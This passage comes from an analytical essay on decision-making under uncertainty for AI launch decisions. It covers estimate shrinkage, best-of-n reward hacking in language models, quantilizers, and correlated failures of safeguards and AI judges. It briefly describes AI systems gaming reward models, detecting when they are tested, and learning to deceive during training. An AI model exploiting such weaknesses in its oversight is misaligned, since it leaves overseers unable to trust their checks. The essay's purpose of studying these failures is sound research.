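The correction does not always favour caution. If all the plans have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the estimates all shrink toward the prior mean by the same proportion and keep their order. Estimates below that mean move up, so a noisy analysis that makes a bold plan look terrible also deserves some scepticism. The cautious plan may also have the noisiest estimate. The 30-year delay in the earlier timing model was the best of many possible launch dates and relied on a guess about how fast safety research would progress, so an agent that shrinks the estimated value of the launch should also shrink that of the delay.

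The correction also matters more when the decision is close. Suppose a laboratory's analysis gives a drastic bet a 60% chance of success, with an error of 20 percentage points. Before the analysis, the laboratory expected such bets to succeed about 30% of the time, give or take 10 points. The formula gives the analysis a weight of 0.2, which makes the corrected chance 36%. If the safe outcome is worth 0.4 of the prize, a linear agent bets only if the chance of success is above 40%, so the correction changes its decision from betting to holding back. If the safe outcome is worth only a hundredth of the prize, the threshold falls to 1% and the agent still bets.

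So shrinking the probability of success does little to restrain a linear agent whose alternative is Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia. The estimated value of success would have to shrink too, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. People who compare charities have long disagreed about whether it should.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticized donors who write down a formula, fill it with rough guesses and give to whatever scores highest. Such a donor could let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, because of a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives.

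Karnofsky's main example concerns extravagant claims. Suppose the value of a person's actions has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The weight on the claim is 1 / (1 + X²), and the posterior mean is

X / (X² + 1).

The formula gives 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. Beyond a certain point, a higher claimed value makes an action less attractive. Karnofsky contrasts this with a donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and so multiplies the claimed value by 0.0001. Despite this apparent caution, the donor would value a claim of one million at 100, while the formula gives one millionth.

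The result depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed at 10 however large the claim was, the weight would stay at 1/101, and a claim of 1,000 would be worth 9.9. Karnofsky's assumption is plausible for a figure reached by multiplying several guesses, since a mistake in any guess changes the product proportionally. It is less plausible for Ord's count of reachable galaxies, which rests on measurements and a well-tested physical theory, though the value of each galaxy is much harder to measure.

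Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but that Karnofsky had conflated the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value with the question of how to calculate that value. Ord thought the post showed only that using raw estimates is the wrong way to calculate it. A linear agent can therefore accept the whole argument without changing what it values.

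Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, thought the objection went deeper. In his view, maximizing expected value may be the right goal, but people who write out probabilities and payoffs often get worse results than people who rely on experience and rules of thumb, because the formulas leave out too much. He compared such explicit calculation to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle. He also argued that how an agent approximates expected value can affect its choices as much as whether it is risk-averse. If that is right, two linear agents with the same goals may differ more from each other than a linear agent differs from a concave one.

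Karnofsky himself doubted that anyone could usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula, because the answer depends on which group of actions supplies the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, illustrated how much this choice matters. He took a published estimate that a treatment programme saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this placed it in the top 5% of such charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500, roughly 17 times as much.

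### Heavy tails

Ord also objected that normal distributions do not fit extreme cases. Values far from the mean are vanishingly rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Book sales are heavy-tailed, for example, since a few titles sell thousands of times as many copies as most others. The effect on shrinkage depends on whether the true values or the errors have the heavy tail.

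Suppose first that true values and errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate then shrinks by half. Now suppose that one plan in a hundred comes from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 10. This gives the prior a heavier tail. Alternatively, suppose the plans are all ordinary but one analysis in a hundred contains a blunder, with an error whose standard deviation is 10. The posterior means are then:

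| Estimate | Both normal | Heavier tail in true values | Heavier tail in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A moderate estimate of 3 shrinks to 1.5 in every column, but the results for an estimate of 10 differ sharply between columns. If some plans are exceptional and analyses are reliable, the agent has almost certainly found an exceptional plan. If plans are ordinary and some analyses contain blunders, the high estimate almost certainly comes from a blunder, and the plan is worth less than one with an estimate of 3.

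Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources produce far more value than nearly all others. If so, true values have a heavy tail, which weakens the case for discounting a very high estimate. But arguments about unprecedented technology probably also have heavy-tailed errors, since a single false premise can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. If both tails in the example are equally heavy, an estimate of 10 still shrinks to 5, as it did with two normal distributions, but the agent now thinks the true value is probably near either 10 or 0. Learning which is right would then be very valuable.

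### Christian Smith's objection

Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) led the main cost-effectiveness analyses at GiveWell. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepted that the curse is serious but argued that the Bayesian remedy seldom works where it is most needed. An organization can derive a prior from its records if it has many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out, but someone comparing new causes has no such records.

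Smith also argues that a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution, so not knowing which of several outcomes will happen doesn't justify treating them all as equally likely. He rejects guessed probabilities too. He imagines asking atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists. Some might say 10%, others 1% and others 0.001%, and none could explain why they chose that number over another. He describes guessing that the chance of whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human mind onto a computer, within his lifetime is 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, before settling on 1 in 1,000. If such numbers go into both the estimate and the prior, a formula can make them seem more reliable than they are.

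This is a strong objection to treating a corrected estimate as precise, but it does not justify using the uncorrected one. An agent that takes a raw estimate literally is also using a prior, one so wide that every value is equally plausible in advance, and that prior is harder to defend than most. Nate Soares, a researcher whom Smith quotes, holds that people must turn all their uncertainty into probabilities to act. Smith denies this. But an agent that follows Smith gives up maximizing expected value in such cases, so it can no longer rely on the calculation that supported the gamble.

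The agent may also need less than a full prior. In the example with two plans, it only has to judge whether the standard deviation of extreme plans is above or below 1.8. If every reasonable prior puts it on the same side of 1.8, the choice among those priors doesn't affect the decision. If some put it above and others below, the agent knows that its analysis has not settled which plan is better.

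Smith recommends evaluating an option with several models, consulting experts who think differently, and favouring projects whose results people can observe. Karnofsky likewise gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The shrinkage formula explains why. If n independent analyses all put the extreme plan's value at 3, each with an error of 3, the error variance of their average is 9/n. With the narrower prior, three analyses raise the posterior mean to 0.75, still below the cautious plan's 0.8, and a fourth raises it to 0.92. Extra evidence can therefore justify the extreme plan as well as count against it. But the analyses must be independent, since errors they all share do not average out.

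A second independent estimate helps even without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that an agent can choose a plan using one set of estimates and then predict its value using another. The second estimate played no part in the selection, so it is still unbiased. In the earlier example, an agent with a safe option worth 0.5 gave it up for a worthless plan 67% of the time. If the agent also required a fresh estimate of the winning plan to exceed 0.5, it would make this mistake only about 21% of the time. A laboratory could apply this by asking a team that did not help design a deployment plan to estimate the plan's value from scratch.

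Formal corrections for overestimation appear to work where there are records of past results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested one in simulations and on real data at Meta. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more reliable ranges of uncertainty, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many experiments can learn how much it usually overestimates its apparent successes. Nobody has a comparable record of launching superintelligence, so the Meta result supports the mathematics but gives little guidance on which prior a government or laboratory should use.

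### When searching harder makes things worse

When the estimates are equally noisy and the plans share a common prior, the plan an agent chooses from a wider search is on average at least as good as one from a narrower search, even though the agent overestimates its value. But if the measure of value becomes unreliable among the plans it scores highest, more search can lower the true value of the plan the agent chooses.

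Suppose an agent scores plans by their rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For 95% of plans the score equals the true value, but the top 5% have found some way to score well and are worthless. If the agent draws n plans at random and takes the one with the highest score, the expected true value is

n / (n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

A random plan is worth 0.45 on average. If the agent samples four plans and picks the one with the highest score, the average value rises to 0.62, the most this rule can achieve. It falls to 0.32 with 20 plans and to less than 0.01 with 100, because a sample that large almost certainly includes one of the worthless plans that score highly. The chosen plan's score keeps rising as the sample grows.

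Language models show the same pattern. A common way to get better answers is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to a question and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The reward model measures quality imperfectly, and a larger n gives more chances for an answer to score well because of the reward model's errors.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for best-of-n and similar methods, the expected true reward can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one experiment, they trained a small reward model on deliberately noisy preference labels and treated a larger model's scores as the true reward. In some runs, true reward rose and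 then fell. In others, selecting by the small model's scores lowered true reward from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding where to stop. It works well in their tests, but it needs a sample of options whose true value is already known. A programmer can get this sample by checking some answers by hand or with a better model, but an agent choosing between permanent futures can't, because it cannot try out a few of them first.

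Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) tested whether a penalty for uncertainty could prevent the decline. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, write up to 512 answers to each question, and counted how often the selected answer was correct. They then trained another network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error meant the answer was probably unlike those the reward model could judge reliably, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score.

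| Test | Reward model alone, best result at any n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed the damage and raised accuracy above the reward model's best result. Yu and colleagues had trained the extra network only on questions of that type. On the other two tests, the reward model's scores were barely related to whether an answer was correct. The penalty recovered part of the loss there, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best.

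Accuracy counts each correct answer equally, so it is linear in correct answers. The penalty raised expected value, even though it looks like risk aversion, because unusually high scores for unusual answers were often mistaken. The experiments used a small model, a weak reward model and questions with known answers, so the size of the effect may be different for strategic decisions. But the effect arose because nobody had tested the measure on the most extreme options, and the same is true of most estimates of what a radical AI plan would achieve.

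### Quantilizers

An agent that cannot tell where its measure fails can limit how hard it optimizes. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule for this, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) introduced it with the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes only profit would pursue it even if that caused a crash.

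A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a competent human trader might do. It ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any harm, then,

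expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. A maximizer would be certain to cause one if a disastrous action had the highest estimate.

Choosing q is difficult. With the flawed score described above, picking at random from the top 31% of plans gives an expected true value of 0.69, better than the best of four. Picking from the top 10% gives 0.46, about the same as a random plan, and picking from the top 5% gives zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that making the rule stricter seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

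*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that quantilizers would sacrifice too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard, because the rule restricts planning everywhere, not only where it is dangerous. The guarantee that a quantilizer's risk is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution also helps only if the base distribution is safe. People's ordinary habits could provide such a distribution for trading shares, but people have no ordinary habits for deciding when to launch a superintelligent system. If half of the available launch plans would end in disaster, a bound of 1/q times that risk gives no protection.

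A linear agent that has properly corrected its estimates does not need a quantilizer, because choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean already maximizes expected value. Quantilizing makes sense for an agent that suspects errors it cannot model, or for developers who do not trust the measure they have given their system. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep that rule when it improves itself or builds a successor, so those developers could not count on the rule to last.

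## When one mistaken model lies behind every estimate

Shrinkage corrects one estimate at a time, but a mistake in one shared model can distort many estimates or safeguards at once. This is called correlated model error. For example, a laboratory may use a single theory of how AI systems behave to predict a plan's success, design its safeguards and train the systems that check its work. If the theory is wrong, all three go wrong together.

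It may seem to follow that the agent should spread its bets over several theories. An agent with linear value has no general reason to do so. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values,

E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y],

whether or not X and Y depend on the same theory. Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of saving 100 lives. Together they save 100 lives in expectation, even if they are certain to succeed or fail together. An agent that values the square root of the number of lives saved does care. It values the pair at about 8.5 if the projects are independent and about 7.1 if they succeed or fail together.

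The same reasoning applies to donors. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that a donor who is not averse to risk has strong reasons, at least at first sight, to give everything to the charity with the highest expected value. The post *pragmatic bayesian diversification of giving* derives this by multiplying each charity's share of the gift by the good it does per unit, then adding up the results. The argument assumes the gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does.

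Correlation matters to a linear agent when outcomes interact, so that the value of one depends on another. The simplest interaction is a product, for which

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. If X and Y each equal 1 when their own event happens and 0 otherwise, then E[XY] is the chance that both events happen, which depends on the correlation.

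### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a laboratory launches a system with three safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

Suppose 2 percentage points of each safeguard's 10% failure rate come from a mistaken assumption behind all three, for example that the system cannot tell when people are testing it. All three safeguards then fail together about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. If a successful launch is worth 1, a disaster 0 and holding back 0.99, a linear agent should launch if the failures are independent but hold back if the safeguards share the mistaken assumption.

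A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the risk only from 2.05% to 2.00%. One that failed 30% of the time but did not rely on the mistaken assumption would lower it to 0.6%. Adding a much less reliable safeguard can therefore reduce the risk far more if it does not share the others' weakness.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) applied this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems safe. They listed seven conditions under which techniques might fail, such as systems learning to deceive early in training, and judged which techniques would fail under each. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI system, or supervision from a weaker model. Dung and Mai judged that all three would fail under the same five conditions.

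Debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal activity. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both could fail if models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on argument rather than measured failure rates.

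Safeguards have overlapped more than people expected in at least one practical case. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two have similar effects, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) mention in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

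The same arithmetic can give a linear agent a reason to diversify. Suppose three research programmes each have a 10% chance of finding a way to control superintelligent AI, and one solution is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27% if the programmes are independent, but only 10% if they all depend on the same idea. The agent should be willing to fund a somewhat less promising idea instead of a third version of the first, because a second solution would add nothing.

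### The chance that the argument is wrong

A laboratory seldom knows how likely its safeguards are to share a mistake. It has an argument that the risk is low, and the argument may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a catastrophe X according to whether the argument A is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety analysis gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose it claims a risk of 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is

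0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. Most of the risk now comes from the possible flaw. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, removing the whole of the claimed risk would justify a delay of about one year. A check that found any flaw in time for the laboratory to repair it would justify a delay of up to about five years.

The 5% and the 10% are guesses, but flaws in scientific arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. In that analysis, the risk of the collider creating a form of matter able to destroy the Earth was less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance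 of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the claimed risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but nobody could have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, even lower than the original. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, rather than an assumption that disaster would follow.

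Repeating a calculation does not correct a mistake in the model behind it. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. A second team using the same model would have made the same mistake.

A second argument for safety is much more useful if it does not share premises with the first. Suppose two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 0.1% as long as either is sound. If their flaws are independent, adding the second argument lowers the overall risk from 0.6% to 0.12%. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a premise that both arguments use, the risk falls only to 0.31%.

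The formula can also favour the bold plan, because X may be a success instead of a catastrophe. Suppose an analysis gives a plan a one-in-a-million chance of producing the best future. If there is a 5% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the plan would then succeed 1% of the time, its overall chance of success is about 0.05%, 500 times the original estimate. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figures for a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 as much as the best future, so this correction would lead a linear agent to switch from preferring that utopia to preferring the gamble.

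This does not make every long shot attractive, because the 1% needs some support of its own. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the possibilities cancel out. The same reply applies to a plan whose only merit is that the case against it might be mistaken.

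### Plans that need every step to work

Safeguards are most useful when they fail independently, but a plan that needs every step to work is more likely to succeed when its steps fail together. Suppose a bold plan has three steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds 73% of the time. If one shared assumption decides whether all three succeed, it succeeds 90% of the time. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the safe outcome 0.8, a linear agent should reject the plan when the steps are independent and accept it when they depend on the shared assumption.

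A partial overlap makes less difference. If 2 of each step's 10 percentage points of failure come from a shared mistake, the plan succeeds 76% of the time instead of 73%. The same overlap raised twentyfold the risk that all three safeguards fail. An agent that wrongly assumes independence can therefore make a much larger proportional error about a stack of safeguards than about a chain of steps.

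Cautious plans can also need every step to work. An international pause requires laboratories to stop, inspectors to catch any that don't, and governments to end the pause when it has served its purpose. If all three depend on the same political goodwill, the pause is more likely to succeed than the product of their separate probabilities.

### Advisers who share a model

An agent often relies on others to find flaws in a plan. Suppose a plan is as likely to be sound as unsound, and each adviser judges such plans correctly 80% of the time. If three independent advisers approve it, the odds that it is sound are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If all three use the same model and always agree, their approval is no more evidence than one adviser's, and the probability is 80%. If a sound plan is worth 1 and an unsound one 0, an agent with a safe outcome worth 0.9 should accept the plan in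 the first case and reject it in the second.

Shared models also make objections rarer. If each of three advisers would object to an unsound plan 80% of the time, at least one would object 99% of the time if they judged independently. If they all used the same model, they would all object 80% of the time, and nobody would correct the mistake the other 20%.

Statisticians summarize this loss as an effective number of independent advisers. If N advisers are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

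N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many advisers the agent consults. In the earlier shrinkage example, the cautious plan was worth 0.8, and four independent analyses raised the value of the extreme plan to 0.92. If the analyses' errors had a correlation of 0.5, four of them would raise it only to 0.45, and adding more could never raise it above 0.55. If the correlation were above about 0.31, no number of analyses could make the extreme plan worth more than the cautious one.

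### How often AI models make the same mistakes

This matters for AI because developers increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would have given 33%. In the second set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and the figures were 42% and 13%.

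More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself.

However, comparing agreement with random choice can overstate how much models have in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how attractive each wrong answer is, so two models may choose the same tempting answer without having anything else in common. A vote between them would still be wrong, whatever the reason for their agreement.

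Goel and colleagues used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Its general form is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflected the accuracy of the models being judged, but after allowing for it, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity and did not establish what caused the pattern.

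More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. Ten less accurate judges, built from five smaller models with two prompts each, made errors with a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5.

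Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's judges more independent of one another but did not always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

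Unanimous agreement can also be misleading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. The nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable readings.

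The best single model usually did as well as the panel or better, both in Kohli's tests and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026):

| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set (Kohli) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relations between sentences, second set (Kohli) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
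| Colombian law, 15 models (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 90.5% | 84.3% |

On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not show which one. An agent may have the same difficulty, because it can't tell which model is best without an answer key. Even so, following the vote may be better than following a model picked at random. In the first row of the table, the average model was right about 68% of the time.

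Estimates of quantities are closer to what an agent needs when it compares plans. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the copies had erred independently, and had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, the typical error would have fallen by at least 74%. Letting the copies debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. An agent that watched the debate could easily mistake this agreement for greater accuracy.

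All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This suggests that a model might underestimate a very large benefit, so a shared error won't necessarily make the bold plan look better than it is. But the questions were about quantities with known answers, so the result is only weak evidence about estimates of the far future.

Some models do make different mistakes. Across 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, while a group of other frontier models had correlations of about 0.90. But Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of earlier versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because both models' errors are calculated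 by subtracting the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, an agent cannot assume that two models whose errors are independent on one task will have independent errors on another.

Human forecasters may provide a separate check. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, and the forecasters' combined predictions were considerably more accurate than any model's. But the study was small and would probably have missed a modest effect.

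### A shared mistake about value

People can eventually check whether a safeguard works, but a belief about what is good is harder to check, and every plan may depend on the same belief. Suppose two moral theories each have a 50% chance of being right, and galaxies used according to the wrong one are worth nothing. A civilization that follows one theory everywhere gets all the possible value or none, while a civilization that divides the galaxies equally between the theories gets half for certain. An agent with concave value prefers to divide them. A linear agent is indifferent, but should give every galaxy to one theory if that theory becomes even slightly more probable than the other.

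That conclusion applies only if the agent has to decide now. As in the earlier example with two bold plans, waiting at a loss of 5% is better if reflection has more than about a 5% chance of exposing a wrong choice. That chance may be much higher if thoughtful people still hold both theories, but it may be close to zero if every AI adviser and everyone who relies on them holds the same one, in which case waiting loses 5% with almost no benefit. So although a linear agent does not need moral disagreement as a hedge, it has reason to preserve it because it may learn from it.

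A mistake about value can also affect how far a civilization spreads. The value of the future is roughly the amount of resources people use multiplied by the value they get from each unit. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If the two are independent, the expected value is 0.25. If the people who understand value best also spread furthest, it could be as high as 0.5. If the fastest expansion comes from people or AI systems that wrongly treat growth as good in itself, it could fall to zero. A linear agent that estimated the two factors separately and multiplied the averages would get 0.25 in all three cases.

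Evidence is mixed on whether AI models share the same values. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models moral dilemmas with six options, each reflecting a different moral concern. The models all tended to choose care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity, which roughly matches the morality of rich Western countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models portrayed moral views as more uniform across cultures, and more permissive, than surveys show, although the models tested included the very old GPT-2.

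By contrast, Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample. The differences grew as models became more capable. If that continues, more capable advisers may disagree more about value even as their factual errors become more alike.

None of this evidence can show that a preference the models share is mistaken. Hossain and colleagues recommend finding shared errors by testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, but nobody has trusted answers about how to use a galaxy. The closest substitute may be the judgments of people who reached their moral views without relying on the same models.

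## What a linear agent gains from cooperation

Agents that disagree about how to use a galaxy can fight over it or reach an agreement. Fighting usually destroys some of what is at stake, and a linear agent counts that loss in full. It may therefore prefer an agreement even though it is indifferent to the risk of a fight. But it gains less by agreeing than an agent with concave value does, and it has more trouble finding partners.

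### Dividing what a fight would destroy

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that to explain why rational leaders fight, we must show what prevented them from making a deal. War harms both sides, so if they had agreed beforehand on the outcome they expected, they could have had it without the losses of fighting. Fearon therefore rejects the usual explanation that each side expects its gains to outweigh its losses.

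Suppose two parties want the same resources. Each has a 50% chance of winning a conflict, which would destroy 20% of the total and leave the rest to the winner. To a party that values resources linearly, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the total, so it accepts any share above 40%. The same is true of its rival, so both prefer any division that gives each of them between 40% and 60% to a conflict. The set of divisions that every party prefers to conflict is called the bargaining range.

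If both parties instead value the square root of their share, fighting is worth 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45, to each. A guaranteed share of 20% is worth the same, so each party accepts anything above 20% and the bargaining range runs from 20% to 80%.

In general, a party with a chance p of winning a conflict that destroys a fraction d accepts any share above p(1 − d) if its value is linear, and above p²(1 − d) if it values the square root. With even odds, the ranges are:

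| Destroyed by conflict | Two linear parties | Two square-root parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% only | 25% to 75% |
| 5% | 47.5% to 52.5% | 24% to 76% |
| 20% | 40% to 60% | 20% to 80% |
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 12.5% to 87.5% |

For two linear parties, the range of settlements both would accept is exactly as wide as the fraction the conflict would destroy, because settling saves them only that fraction. Parties with square-root utility also gain by avoiding the uncertainty, so their range for a conflict that destroys nothing is as wide as the linear parties' range for one that destroys half of everything.

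When a linear party faces a square-root party, the linear party's share can be between 40% and 80%. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, gives it about 62%. A linear agent therefore does better against a risk-averse rival than against another linear agent.

Fearon assumes that leaders do not like risk for its own sake. He compares a leader who does to a compulsive gambler, and suggests Hitler as a possible case. A linear agent is not such a gambler, since it would take a guaranteed 41% share over a fight that yields 40% on average.

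Fearon also assumes that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Two princes cannot each have half a throne, but one could pay the other to withdraw, or they could draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a lottery with the same odds as the war is always better than the war, because it destroys nothing. A linear agent also values an even chance of winning the prize as much as half the prize, so it should find disputes over indivisible prizes easier to settle than a concave agent does. However, the loser must then accept the lottery's result.

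### When both sides expect to win

Optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. If both parties in the example are certain they will win, each demands 80% and no division satisfies them both. Two linear parties can settle only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125%. If each puts its chance at 70%, each demands 56% and they fight. Two square-root parties with the same estimates would each demand only 39%, so they could settle. If their estimates were equal, they would fight only if both were above 79%.

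Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds. But each party may have secrets, such as the quality of its weapons or how long its population would endure a war. AI developers have similar secrets about their unreleased models. The parties could avoid misjudging the odds by sharing what they know, but a weak party has a reason to claim to be strong, because it would get a better deal if believed. A strong party then has trouble proving that it is telling the truth.

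Someone who does not know how strong a rival is must choose between a generous offer that the rival will surely accept and a smaller one that it may reject. Suppose a government faces a linear rival that is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning a conflict, or weak, with a 30% chance. A conflict would again destroy 20% of the total. A strong rival would accept an offer of at least 56% of the total, and a weak one would accept at least 24%.

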